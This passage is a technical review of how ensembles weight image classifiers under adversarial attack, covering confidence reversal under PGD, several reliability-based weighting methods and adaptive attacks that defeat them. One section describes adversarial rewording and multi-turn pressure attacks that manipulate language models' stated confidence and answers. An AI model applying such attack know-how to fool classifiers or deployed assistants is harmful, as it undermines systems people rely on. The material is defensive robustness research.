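Grabinski and colleagues report an average calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.67 for ordinary models and 0.19 for robust ones. These figures need some caution, because an error of 0.67 is hard to reconcile with models that are both accurate and confident. In Kalita and Singh's tests on CIFAR-10, for example, ResNet-20 had an accuracy of 92.1% and an average confidence of 96.3%, a gap of about 4 percentage points. The comparison of average confidence for right and wrong predictions doesn't depend on the calibration figures. The study also had too few robust ImageNet models to support general conclusions about larger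 photographs. Among the ImageNet models available, an ordinary model's confidence was the best guide to errors on clean images, and the largest robust model's confidence was the best guide under both attacks.

To measure how strong the reversal can be, Kalita and Singh attacked the 14 CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at three strengths, allowing each pixel to shift by up to 2, 4 or 8 steps out of 255. They then tested how well several scores separated clean images from attacked ones. In the table below, an AUROC of 1 means every clean image gets a better score than every attacked one.

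| Score | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Consistency under mild changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Distance from training data (Mahalanobis) | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Movement of internal features under mild changes | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

At the strongest setting, an attacked image had a higher confidence than a randomly chosen clean one about 98% of the time. Confidence was also a poor indicator of errors. When Kalita and Singh mixed clean images with images attacked at 2 steps, a correct prediction had a higher confidence than an incorrect one only 32% of the time.

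### Consistency as a check on confidence

The consistency score in the table comes from making six mild changes to each image: a rotation of 2 degrees, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, a little noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. The score is the average of two quantities. One is the share of changes that keep the label the same, and the other is 1 minus the average change in confidence. If four of the six changes keep the label and the confidence moves by 0.10 on average, the score is (0.667 + 0.90)/2 = 0.78.

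On clean data, this was worse than simply using confidence. For the convolutional networks, its AUROC for detecting errors was 0.819 against 0.876, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. Kalita and Singh explain why with an inequality. Suppose the top class leads its nearest rival by 3 in the logits. A blur can only flip the label if it lowers the top logit and raises a rival's by a combined total of at least 3. More generally, if d is the length of the list of changes in the logits, a flip is possible only when

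logit margin ≤ √2 × d

The classifier's output already contains the margin, so consistency can add information only if right and wrong predictions with the same margin move by different amounts. On clean images, instability mostly reflected a small margin. Among predictions with similar margins, the size of the movement predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.515, close to chance.

An attack changes this because it inflates the margin of a wrong prediction, and a mild blur or compression may undo part of its effect. Kalita and Singh recorded their prediction that consistency would do better under attack before running the experiment, and it beat confidence in all 42 runs at each strength. Without an attack, consistency also ranked errors better than the margin did under several kinds of random noise, by 0.05 to 0.11 in AUROC. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 38 percentage points under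 this noise. Under blur, consistency was about 0.04 worse than the margin.

This is difficult to exploit without knowing what kind of damage to expect. Kalita and Singh trained a model to combine consistency with confidence. Training it on labelled examples of the same noise raised the AUROC by 0.13, while training it only on clean images raised it by 0.009. An ensemble that switches from confidence to consistency would therefore need a way to detect when confidence has stopped working.

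Kalita and Singh also tried an attack that looks for a wrong label that stays stable under the six changes. With a heavy emphasis on stability, attacked images appeared more consistent than clean ones, and the AUROC for telling them apart fell to 0.09 at 4 steps. But this attack changed only 6% of predictions, whereas plain PGD changed 98%. A lighter emphasis was more useful to the attacker, changing 70% of predictions and lowering the AUROC to 0.67, from 0.81 under plain PGD. Kalita and Singh did not test stronger adaptive attacks and do not claim that the method is robust.

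### Confidence that language models state

A language model can write a confidence next to its answer, such as "B, 80%". People can use this figure as they would a softmax output, although it is part of the generated text. *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (Obadinma and Zhu, 2025) tested attacks that reworded questions while trying to preserve their meaning, and kept whichever changes lowered the stated confidence. Most of the tests used Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, which are now old models.

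The answers often changed much more than the confidence did. An attack that replaced, swapped and deleted words lowered average confidence by 7.6 percentage points across the tests, but it changed 42% of the correct answers. On medical questions, the average confidence of GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning fell from 96.6% to 94.8%, while 24% of its correct answers became wrong. These attacks were designed to lower confidence, so they don't show how confident an attacker could make a wrong answer. The averages also combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show which had higher confidence after the attack.

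*Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) applied adversarial pressure over several turns of conversation to reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Confidence predicted whether an answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.57, and the models were nearly as confident when wrong as when right. One suggested cause is that fluent reasoning raises confidence whether or not the facts are correct. Confidence still had some value, since the right answers with the lowest confidence were the most likely to change under pressure, at a rate of 9.3%.

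Attackers can also change a model's confidence without changing its answer. In one test in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), such an attack on a filter that accepts only confident answers reduced the accuracy of the accepted answers from 74.4% to 18.2%.

### From one attacked model to an ensemble

None of these attack studies compares the confidence of right and wrong ensemble members on the same attacked input. Their results make it plausible that a fooled member will often be the most confident, but results from a single attacked model may not hold for an ensemble.

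On images attacked at 4 steps, Kalita and Singh found that a right prediction was more confident than a wrong one only 10% of the time. But plain PGD had changed 98% of the predictions, so the few that were still right probably had low confidence because the attack had almost changed them too. In an ensemble, the right predictions may instead come from members that the attack was not made for, and their confidence may hardly fall if the attack transfers poorly. The comparison between attacked and clean images is closer to this situation, and attacked images usually had the higher confidence there too.

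Even so, the AUROC depends only on which predictions are more confident, not on how much more. Under a plain average, two correct members can still outweigh a fooled one that is only slightly more confident.

The members may also differ in how confident they are in general. A network whose confidence is always about 99% and one whose confidence is always about 70% could each have a high AUROC, since AUROC depends only on how each network's confidence ranks its own predictions. Comparing their confidence on the same image would still favour the first network almost every time, whichever was right. The results of Grabinski and colleagues suggest that this could be a serious problem for an ensemble that mixes ordinary and adversarially trained members, because the ordinary members are more confident in general and, under PGD, more likely to be wrong.

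Suppose that two robust members are right with 70% confidence and an ordinary member is wrong with 99% confidence. A majority vote picks the right class, but a plain average, which is the mildest form of confidence weighting, fails because it gives the wrong class 53%. Temperature scaling could make the members' confidence more comparable on ordinary images, but lowering a member's confidence when it is fooled would also lower its confidence when it is right.

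## Other ways to estimate reliability and how they performed

Researchers have tried several signals other than plain confidence to estimate how likely a prediction is to be right. Some train a network on attacks to recognise bad predictions, some use each member's own uncertainty, some rely on one member that is known to be robust, and some compare altered copies of the same input. Most of these methods date from 2022 to 2024. Their accuracy figures aren't comparable because the members, training and attacks differ. The most informative results come from experiments that keep the members the same and change only the rule for combining them.

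### A trained estimate of the true class's probability

*Synergy-of-Experts* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a second output to each member of an ensemble. Besides the usual class probabilities, each member outputs a single number that estimates the probability it assigned to the true class. The ensemble uses the prediction of the member with the highest estimate, so that member has a weight of 1 and the others have a weight of 0.

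The probability a member gives the true class differs from its softmax confidence, which is the probability it gives its predicted class. The two are equal when the prediction is right and can be far apart when it is wrong. In the earlier example of one fooled member and two correct ones, choosing the member with the highest confidence picks the fooled one. The members give the true class 75%, 75% and 1%, so choosing by those probabilities picks a correct one.

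The ensemble can't compute these probabilities in use because the true class is unknown, but the labels are available during training. For each training image, Cui and colleagues use PGD to make one adversarial version against each member, and they run every version through every member. They then train each member's second output to match the probability that its first output gave to the true class. In a second stage, they attack the ensemble as a whole. Each step of the attack targets whichever member the ensemble currently follows, which can produce images that fool all the members without being the worst case for any one of them.

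The adversarial images are essential to this training because a network classifies nearly all of its ordinary training images correctly, and for a correctly classified image the confidence equals the probability of the true class. If the second output were trained only on ordinary images, it would mostly learn to repeat the confidence.

Selection also lets the members specialise. In a majority vote of three members, at least two must resist an attack, but with selection one is enough if the ensemble can identify it. Training therefore concentrates on the member that already handles each adversarial image best, so the others can learn to handle different images.

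Cui and colleagues argue that an ideal selector, which always follows the member with the lowest loss, is at least as accurate as a majority vote. They reason that if the majority is right, at least one member is right and the selector will follow it. This is true for two classes but can fail for three. For example, one member might give the true class 45% and a wrong class 55%, while the other two give the true class 40% and each wrong class 30%. The majority is right, but the first member has the lowest loss, so the selector follows it and is wrong.

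The experiments used CIFAR-10 and small ResNet-20 networks. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 attacked test images when the attacker knows every parameter. The limit is the largest change allowed to any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each system's adversarial training used the same limit as the attack.

| Limit | Best of four other ensembles | Synergy-of-Experts | Synergy-of-Experts when the attack also targets the second output |
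|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 67.9% | 72.0% | 70.9% |
| 0.03 | 41.1% | 47.8% | 45.6% |
| 0.07 | 20.3% | 24.0% | 21.8% |

Against transferred attacks the advantage nearly disappears. In the harder of two tests, an image counted as correct only if the system correctly classified all 30 adversarial versions of it. At a limit of 0.03, Synergy-of-Experts scored 75.1% and the best alternative 74.4%. At 0.01 it was slightly behind, with 83.1% against 84.2%. It was also less accurate on ordinary images than one of the other ensembles, with 80.2% against 85.4% after training at a limit of 0.03.

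These comparisons are between whole systems, so they don't separate the benefit of the selection rule from the benefit of training the members to specialise. The method still relies on the second output working on attacks unlike those in its training. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that this output, a simple linear layer, can itself be attacked.

### Uncertainty that each member predicts

A member can also output an estimate of the uncertainty in its own probabilities. *Dynamic ensemble selection based on Deep Neural Network Uncertainty Estimation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) selects the member with the lowest uncertainty for each image.

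Each member outputs a positive number for every class. The proportions between these numbers give the class probabilities, and their total indicates how much evidence lies behind them. With two classes, the outputs 1 and 1 mean that each class has a probability of 50%, and so do 100 and 100. But the first pair describes a member for which any probability from 0% to 100% is equally plausible, while the second describes one that is nearly sure the probability is close to 50%. Mathematically, the outputs are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over lists of probabilities. Qin and colleagues measure its spread by the differential entropy

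H = −∫ p(μ) ln p(μ) dμ

where μ is a possible list of probabilities and p(μ) is its density. A lower value means a narrower distribution. For the outputs 1 and 1 the entropy is 0, and for 100 and 100 it is about −1.9.

This measure depends on confidence. Outputs of 100 and 1, which correspond to 99% confidence, have an entropy of about −3.6, which is lower than for outputs of 100 and 100, even though their total is only about half as large. The ensemble would therefore select a fooled member with a large output for the wrong class. The uncertainty helps only if training makes it respond to attacks.

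Qin and colleagues derive ten ensemble members from one trained network. Each member multiplies the shared weights by its own small set of factors, and a training penalty pushes these sets apart. The training images come in pairs, one ordinary and one altered by PGD. One part of the loss rewards each member for having different uncertainties on the two images. Another part combines the members, giving less weight to uncertain ones, and rewards the combination for classifying the altered image correctly. As a result, members with high uncertainty on an attacked image don't have to classify it correctly.

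The comparison of selection rules is useful because every rule uses the same ten members. The adversarial inputs are CIFAR-10 images made to attack four other networks, so the attack depends on transfer. MIM, a variant of PGD, adds momentum to the steps, which often helps an attack transfer.

| Rule | Ordinary images | PGD, 8 steps out of 255 | MIM, 8 steps | MIM, 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
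| Least uncertain member | 90.0% | 74.4% | 67.9% | 44.1% |
| Two least uncertain members | 90.0% | 74.4% | 67.8% | 19.9% |
| All ten, with uncertain members discounted | 86.3% | 70.7% | 66.0% | 43.9% |
| Plain average of all ten | 83.4% | 67.7% | 58.4% | 21.7% |

Under PGD, an average of only 1.68 of the ten members classified each image correctly. Picking a member at random would have succeeded about 17% of the time, while picking the least uncertain one succeeded 74% of the time, so uncertainty was clearly useful for identifying good predictions. Plain averaging also did far better than the number of correct members would suggest, so either the correct members tended to be more confident than the others or the wrong ones spread their probability over different classes. Plain averaging scored slightly higher than selection, 80.2% to 79.0%, against one attack that varies the image while computing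 its gradients.

The results were much worse when the attacker knew the members' parameters. Qin and colleagues let the attacker target the average of the ten outputs, and PGD with a limit of 8 steps reduced the system's accuracy to 0.75%. Even this attack did not try to change which member the ensemble selected. Starting from an adversarially trained network raised the accuracy to 37.4%, but an ordinary ensemble of three adversarially trained networks reached 48.1%.

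Doubling the limit to 16 steps reversed that order. The selecting ensemble's accuracy rose to 43.3%, and the ordinary one's fell to 22.8%. Every change within 8 steps is also within 16, so the best attack can't get weaker as the limit grows. The attack at 16 steps therefore evidently missed successful changes that the smaller limit already allowed, and the 43.3% overstates the system's robustness. This holds even if larger changes also improve the uncertainty estimates, as Qin and colleagues suggest they may, for a similar rise under transferred attacks.

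### A network that learns the weights

An ensemble can use another network, trained to turn the members' outputs into weights, instead of always following the least uncertain member. *Towards Trustworthy Web Attack Detection* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) does this in a system that classifies web requests as normal or as one of several kinds of website attack, such as database commands hidden in a request.

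Each member first encodes the request as a list of numbers. A Gaussian process then compares this encoding with those of training examples, and gives a wider range of possible outputs the further away they are. By sampling from this range many times, the member obtains an average probability for each class and a covariance matrix, which records how much the probabilities vary and whether they move together.

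The weighting network computes one list of numbers, K, from each member's covariance matrix and another, Q, from all the members' probabilities for a given class. The weights for that class are

weights = softmax(K · Q / √d)

where d is the length of the lists. The better a member's K matches Q, the more weight it gets, and the softmax makes the weights add up to one. A member can therefore have a large weight for one class and a small weight for another. The training uses labelled requests and penalises wrong answers, high uncertainty in the combined prediction and large parameters in the weighting network.

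On one collection of requests, the system was right 98.3% of the time, compared with 97.7% for a plain average of networks trained from different random starting points. On a second collection, the system was right 91.7% of the time and the plain average 91.4%. These differences reflect the Gaussian processes as well as the weights. In a closer test of the weights, removing the uncertainty from the weighting network's inputs while keeping the rest of the system lowered accuracy on the first collection by only 0.09 percentage points.

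The requests in these tests were attacks on websites, not inputs altered to fool a classifier, so the results provide little evidence about adversarial robustness. The Gaussian process measures distance between a neural network's encodings of requests. If an attacker can alter a request so that its encoding lands among those of normal requests, the member will be wrong and its variance will be low. Distance from the training data did fairly well in Kalita and Singh's tests on images, but their attack was not designed to reduce it. A weighting network trained only on unaltered inputs also has no examples showing that low variance can be misleading.

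### An accurate member mixed with a robust one

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so an engineer may have one network that is more accurate on those and another that is harder to fool. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, combine two such networks in a weighted average of their probabilities:

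P = (1 − α) × P_accurate + α × P_robust

The weight α is at least ½. If it were any lower, an attacker who made the accurate member 100% confident in a wrong class would win regardless of the robust member's output. When α is above ½, the robust member can overrule the other, but only if it is confident enough. In the worst case the fooled member adds 1 − α to the wrong class. The robust member then has to put the true class ahead of that class by more than

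(1 − α) / α

which is 0.67 for α = 0.6 and 0.25 for α = 0.8.

With α = 0.6, a robust member that gives the true class 80% and the attacker's class 10% narrowly outweighs an accurate member that is certain of the attacker's class. The true class gets 0.6 × 0.80 = 0.48, and the attacker's class gets 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.46. On an ordinary image, the same rule can let the accurate member correct the robust member's mistake. If the robust member gives the wrong class 50% and the correct class 30%, and the accurate member is certain of the correct class, the mixture gives the correct class 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.58 and the wrong class 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.30.

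The mixture works well if the robust member's margins are usually above the threshold when it is right under attack, and usually below it when it is wrong about an ordinary image. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, find this pattern in various adversarially trained networks and call it the "benign confidence property". Networks with only ordinary training don't have it, because their wrong predictions under attack often have margins very close to 1. Grabinski and colleagues find the same contrast under PGD.

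Confidence is still useful for weighting members. The mixture works only because the robust member's influence grows with its own margin, which is a form of confidence weighting. But the rule also depends on the engineer knowing in advance which member is robust, which the confidence figures don't show. Setting α above ½ uses that knowledge to give the robust member extra weight on every input.

MixedNUTS goes further and treats the two members' confidence in opposite ways. It discards the accurate member's confidence by always assigning 100% to the class that member predicts. This hardly strengthens the member's mistakes under attack, because it was already close to 100% confident in them. It does strengthen the member's correct predictions on ordinary images, some of which had lower confidence.

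For the robust member, MixedNUTS makes large margins larger and small ones smaller. It first rescales the logits for each image so that they have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It then adds a constant c and applies a function called GELU, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and moves negative ones close to zero. If the result for a class is u, the new logit is

s × sign(u) × |u|^p

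where s and p are two more constants. To see the effect, take s = 0.4 and p = 3, which are illustrative values. If u is 2, 0 and 0 for three classes, the softmax margin rises from 0.68 to 0.89. If u is 1, 0.8 and 0, it falls from 0.083 to 0.071. Temperature scaling would move both margins in the same direction.

The method needs no further training of either network. Bai and colleagues attack the robust member on a small set of labelled images and record its margins on those it still gets right. For each of 512 combinations of s, p and c, they find the threshold that a chosen share of these margins, such as 98%, exceeds. They then count the robust member's mistakes on ordinary images with margins above that threshold, since the accurate member can't be relied on to correct those. The best combination has the fewest such mistakes, and its threshold q gives the mixing weight as α = 1/(1 + q).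 The search takes less than ten seconds on a laptop, but running the attack on 1,000 CIFAR-100 images takes about an hour on one graphics processor.

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS was 7.86 percentage points more accurate on clean images than the best single robust model and only 0.87 points less accurate under attack. The attacks included AutoAttack (a standard collection of strong attacks) and versions adapted to the mixture.

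The earlier system can also vary α from image to image. Bai and colleagues turn a detector of adversarial inputs into a network that sets α, and train it on attacks that include some aimed at the combined system. On CIFAR-100, the system reached 85.2% accuracy on clean images, ten points above every model then listed on the RobustBench leaderboard. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 38.7%, which made it the second most robust model on the list. Mixing mostly recovers accuracy on ordinary images. It helps little when the attack also fools the robust member, because the accurate member will usually be wrong as well.

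The remaining assumption is that the robust member's margin stays informative under new kinds of attack. Grabinski and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, since they found that robust models' confidence predicted errors no better than ordinary models' confidence under Squares. However, MixedNUTS lost little robustness against AutoAttack, a collection of attacks that includes a version of Squares. Bai and colleagues also report that their mixture was more robust than its robust member alone when other researchers tested it on kinds of attack that its training had not covered. A separate concern is that the network that sets α is effective against the types of attack it learned from but may not recognise others.

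### Agreement between altered copies of an image

Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, estimate reliability without labels or adversarial training. Their method, SAFER, makes several altered copies of each image and gives more weight to the copies that agree with the rest.

SAFER is for networks that keep adjusting themselves after deployment, using the unlabelled images they receive. These adjustments help when the new images differ from the training data, such as when a network trained on photographs has to classify paintings. They also give an attacker a second way to do damage, because an adversarial image can both cause a wrong prediction and lead to bad adjustments that affect later predictions.

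The weights come from four steps:

1. Make four random copies of each image. Each copy has up to three changes, and at least one has to be a blur or a filter that removes fine detail. Together with the original, this gives five views.
2. Run all the views through the network and take the features that it computes just before its final prediction. Standardise each feature across the batch of 64 images.
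3. For each view, calculate the average correlation r between its features and those of the other four views.
4. Set any negative r to zero, drop the view with the lowest r, and divide the others by their total to get the weights.

If the original has r = 0.2 and the copies have 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, SAFER drops the original and gives the copies weights of 0.25, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. The ensemble then outputs the weighted average of the copies' class probabilities. The reasoning is that blurring and filtering weaken the adversarial pattern in every copy, so the original should stand out when an image is adversarial.

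Koziak and Guo tested several weighting rules with the same kinds of copies. The table gives average accuracy on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, when the attacker alters none, half or all of the images. The altered images were PGD attacks made against a separate network. Every row uses the same method of adjusting the network after deployment.

| Rule | No attack | Half attacked | All attacked |
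|---|---|---|---|
| Original image only | 85.4% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| JPEG compression only | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
| Five views, equal weights | 84.3% | 80.4% | 76.8% |
| Five views, more weight for more certain predictions | 84.6% | 80.2% | 76.2% |
| Five views, weighted by agreement | 84.5% | 80.6% | 78.4% |
| Agreement, with the lowest view dropped | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from simply altering the image. JPEG compression alone raises accuracy by 48 points when every image is adversarial. Weighting by agreement and dropping a view raises accuracy by 3 points over equal weights, which is a fair measure of the rule's contribution to the whole system, including its effect on later adjustments.

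The fourth row uses a form of confidence weighting, since it gives more influence to predictions whose probability is concentrated on fewer classes. It was 0.2 points more accurate than equal weights without an attack and 0.6 points less accurate with one, as the theory predicts. But the full method's accuracy varied by 0.2 to 1.3 points across repeated runs on the separate types of image, so this is weak evidence against confidence weighting.

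SAFER also sets its weights for the whole batch rather than for each image. If half of the 64 images are adversarial, all 64 originals still get the same weight. The method is therefore closer to judging which kind of copy is reliable in that batch than to judging individual predictions, which may be why agreement adds so little when only half of the images are adversarial.

A variant called SAFER-A adjusts the weight for each image. It compares the features of the original with the average features of the copies and gives the original less weight when they differ. On paintings, this raised accuracy from 80.1% to 82.6% when there was no attack, but lowered it from 71.7% to 48.4% when every image was adversarial. The settings explain much of the loss, because the original gets a weight of about 0.51 when it agrees perfectly with the copies and still gets 0.28 when its features are unrelated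 to theirs. The standard version can drop the original entirely.

The method assumes that most copies escape the attack. This was reasonable for images made to attack another network, and replacing PGD with AutoAttack on that other network hardly changed the result. When the attacker accounted for the random copies, accuracy on paintings fell to 6–7%, and equal weights did about as badly as weighting by agreement. If an alteration survives blurring and filtering, the copies can agree on the wrong class.

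### When each signal misleads

The table lists what each method needs to produce its weights and when those weights would favour a wrong prediction.

| Signal | Method | Supervision needed | When the signal misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of the true class | Synergy-of-Experts, Cui and colleagues | Labelled images and attacks on each member and on the ensemble | The attack raises the estimate of a fooled member, or is unlike those in training |
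| Predicted uncertainty | Dynamic ensemble selection, Qin and colleagues | Labelled images, each with a PGD version | A fooled member has a large output for a wrong class and small ones for the rest |
| Members' probabilities and covariances | Weighting network for web requests, Zhou and colleagues | Labelled requests | The encoding of an altered request is close to those of another class |
| Margin of a robust member | MixedNUTS, Bai and colleagues | One robust network, and attacks on it for a small labelled set | The robust member is wrong with a large margin, or right with a small one |
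| Detection of adversarial inputs | Adaptive smoothing, Bai and colleagues | One robust network, and labelled images with a range of attacks | The detector doesn't recognise the attack and gives the accurate member too much weight |
| Agreement between copies | SAFER, Koziak and Guo | None after the network's original training | The attack survives in most of the copies |

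## Attacks designed against the weighting rule

If an ensemble's weights depend on the input, one small alteration to the input can cause an error by changing what the members predict, how much each prediction counts, or both. A fixed attack only tries to change the predictions. If it fails, the weights may be good, or they may never have been attacked.

In the earlier example, two correct members give the wrong class 25% each and a fooled third gives it 99%. If the reliability estimates are good on this input and lead to weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, the wrong class gets 32% and the ensemble is right. A fixed attack can push the third member to 100%, but this adds only 0.1 percentage points to the wrong class. An attacker who knows the rule can leave all three predictions alone and look for a change to the input that raises the third member's weight from 0.10 to 0.34, which gives the wrong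 class just over 50%.

The difference also appears in the gradient, which tells the attacker how small changes to the input affect the output. Let p_i be the probability that member i gives the wrong class, and let the weights w_i add up to 1. The ensemble gives the wrong class P = Σ w_i p_i, and the gradient of P is

∇P = Σ w_i ∇p_i + Σ (p_i − P) ∇w_i

The left sum covers changes in the predictions, and the right sum, which a fixed attack leaves out, covers changes in the weights. In the example, raising the fooled member's probability by one percentage point raises P by 0.1 points, while moving 0.01 of weight to that member from the other two raises P by 0.74 points.

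Rules that select a single member complicate the gradient calculation, because most tiny changes to the input leave their weights the same and the rest make the weights jump between 0 and 1. The gradient through the weights is therefore zero almost everywhere, so an attack that relies on exact gradients will miss changes to the input that would make the ensemble select a different member. A common remedy is to run the real system to get its outputs but use a smooth approximation of it to compute gradients.

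### Combinations of weak defences

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) asked whether several weak defences combine to make a strong one. They designed attacks on three combinations, aiming to defeat every part of each at once. They measured how large a change each attack needed, rather than fixing a limit on it. The measure was the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1.

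One of the combinations, feature squeezing, resembles the later methods that compare altered copies of an image. It runs the same classifier on the original image, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy, and flags the image as adversarial if the predicted probabilities differ too much. Its designers had reported 99.74% detection accuracy against attacks not designed to evade it. The attack by He and colleagues evaded it on every test image. The attack changed images of handwritten digits by 4.76 on average, compared with 3.86 for a classifier that only reduced the colours and 1.38 for one with no defence. It changed CIFAR-10 photographs by 0.60 on average, compared with 0.21 for a classifier with no defence.

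The attack also reversed the disagreement signal. On CIFAR-10, the disagreement score averaged 0.168 for adversarial images and 0.225 for untouched ones, so the copies of an adversarial image agreed more than the copies of an untouched one. A rule that weighted by agreement would have given the adversarial images more weight.

Another combination used one classifier for all the classes and many specialists, each trained on a subset of classes that attacks tend to confuse. It relied on the idea that an attacker couldn't fool them all, so low agreement would expose an adversarial image. He et al. produced images of digits on which the general classifier and every relevant specialist agreed on a wrong class they had chosen at random. The average change to an image was 2.50, which was 81% more than for a single undefended classifier but still small.

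The last combination joined three detectors that different researchers had developed separately, and raised an alarm if any of them did. The change needed on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 to 0.18. Transfer between detectors helps to explain why the extra ones added so little. Two of the detectors were trained, and the third measures how close an image's internal features are to those of the training data. Images made to evade one of the trained detectors also evaded the third 92% or 96% of the time, depending on which one they targeted. Images made to evade the third evaded the trained detectors only about 20% of the time. Detectors with quite different designs can therefore share weaknesses, though not always equally.

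These combinations made attacks somewhat harder, but He and colleagues object that the added difficulty was small and that the original tests, which used only fixed attacks, made the defences look far stronger than they were.

By 2020 most designers of new defences ran some adaptive tests, but these were often incomplete. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Three were ensembles, and a fourth averaged one network's predictions over random mixtures of images. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10, with the limit on the change to each pixel in brackets.

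| Defence | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy after re-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting codes | 57% (0.031) | Under 5% (0.031) |
| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% (0.01) | 0% (0.01) |
| EMPIR, members with different numerical precision | 13.5% (0.1) | 1.5% (0.031) |
| Mixup inference, random mixtures | About 57% (0.031) | 43.9% (0.031) |

In the first system, each member answers its own yes-or-no question about the class, and the ensemble picks the class whose list of answers matches most closely. The code passed the members' outputs through a chain of logarithms and exponentials that made the gradients numerically unstable, so attacks that used them failed. The original results showed nearly 40% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.5, which was a sign that the attacks were failing. At that limit an attacker can make all images identical by turning every pixel mid-grey,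 so no classifier can be right on much more than 10% of images from ten equally common classes.

The diversity ensemble's designers had run several of their attacks for only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 7% by using more and larger steps and repeating the attack a few times. A different type of attack made the ensemble misclassify the remaining images.

EMPIR takes a majority vote, which has no useful gradient, so Tramèr and colleagues attacked the unweighted average of the members' probabilities instead. The average is an imperfect target because fooling two of the three members is enough to win the vote, but the attack succeeded, even with a smaller perturbation limit than in the original test.

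Mixup inference blends the image with randomly chosen others and averages the predictions. Its designers attacked it by averaging several finished adversarial images, none of which worked well. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged over random mixes within each step of the attack. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, barely above the 42.5% for the same network without the defence, so about 13 of the 14.5 points of reported benefit disappeared.

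### How averaging hides gradients

Each of the 2020 failures had its own cause, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) identified two problems that affect ensembles in general, both of which make standard attacks overestimate robustness.

The softmax causes one form of gradient masking, in which a defence's gradients don't point towards the nearest adversarial inputs. If a member gives a class a probability of p, a small change in the raw score for that class changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.24 at 60% but only 0.0001 at 99.99%. Many ensembles average their members' softmax outputs, so a member that is right with very high confidence contributes almost nothing to the gradient. The attack then relies almost entirely on members that were already unsure. The confident member may be just as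 easy to fool, but the gradient contains little information about how to fool it.

Confidence weighting can have the same problem in its weights. CBW-D computes its weights from softmax margins, which also barely respond to small changes when a member is very confident. A test that follows the gradient through these weights may therefore still miss successful attacks.

The other problem comes from training members to be different. Several defences push the members' gradients in different directions so that an attack on one won't transfer to the rest. When an attacker adds these gradients together, they partly cancel out. According to Yu and colleagues, an ordinary attack can fool most of the members while the ensemble remains right. An attacker can also fool the ensemble without fooling most of its members.

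MORA exploits this by weighting each member in the attack according to how strongly the ensemble's output responds to that member. The weights change as the attack proceeds. Yu and colleagues tested ensembles that average softmax outputs, add raw scores or take a vote. To attack a vote, they divided the raw scores by 0.1 before applying the softmax. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 then give the top class a softmax output of 99.995%, which is close to a full vote but still has a gradient.

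Most of the defences had robustness at or near 0% against MORA, with perturbations limited to 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100. Both limits are stricter than the usual 0.031. In ensembles that add raw scores, the attack could succeed even when most members still gave the right answer. One fooled member can outweigh the rest because raw scores, like log-odds, have no upper limit.

Philippon and Gagné (2023) agree in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* that most ensemble defences remain vulnerable to adaptive attacks. But they report that a redesigned version of the error-correcting approach was more robust than regular ensembles, and that adversarial training made it more robust still.

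### A rule that ignores outliers

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, designed a rule specifically to stop one overconfident member from deciding the outcome. The rule, CrossMax, neither trusts confidence nor estimates reliability. It limits the influence of extreme scores in three steps:

1. Subtract each member's highest raw score from all its scores, so that its top class has a score of 0.
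2. For each class, subtract the highest of the members' new scores for that class.
3. For each class, take the median of the members' scores, or the score at some other fixed rank, and choose the class with the highest result.

An invented example with one fooled member shows the effect:

| | Cat (true class) | Dog | Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Member B | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Fooled member | 0 | 20 | 0 |
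| Mean of the scores | 1.7 | 7.3 | 0 |
| CrossMax with the median | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The mean chooses dog and CrossMax chooses cat. Raising the fooled member's score from 20 to 1,000 would not change the CrossMax result.

The full defence applies this rule to predictions from several layers of one network. The network receives the image at four resolutions, with random noise and small shifts. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that when an attack makes the final layer classify a dog as a car, earlier layers often still classify it as a dog. They reported accuracies of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, without adversarial training. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

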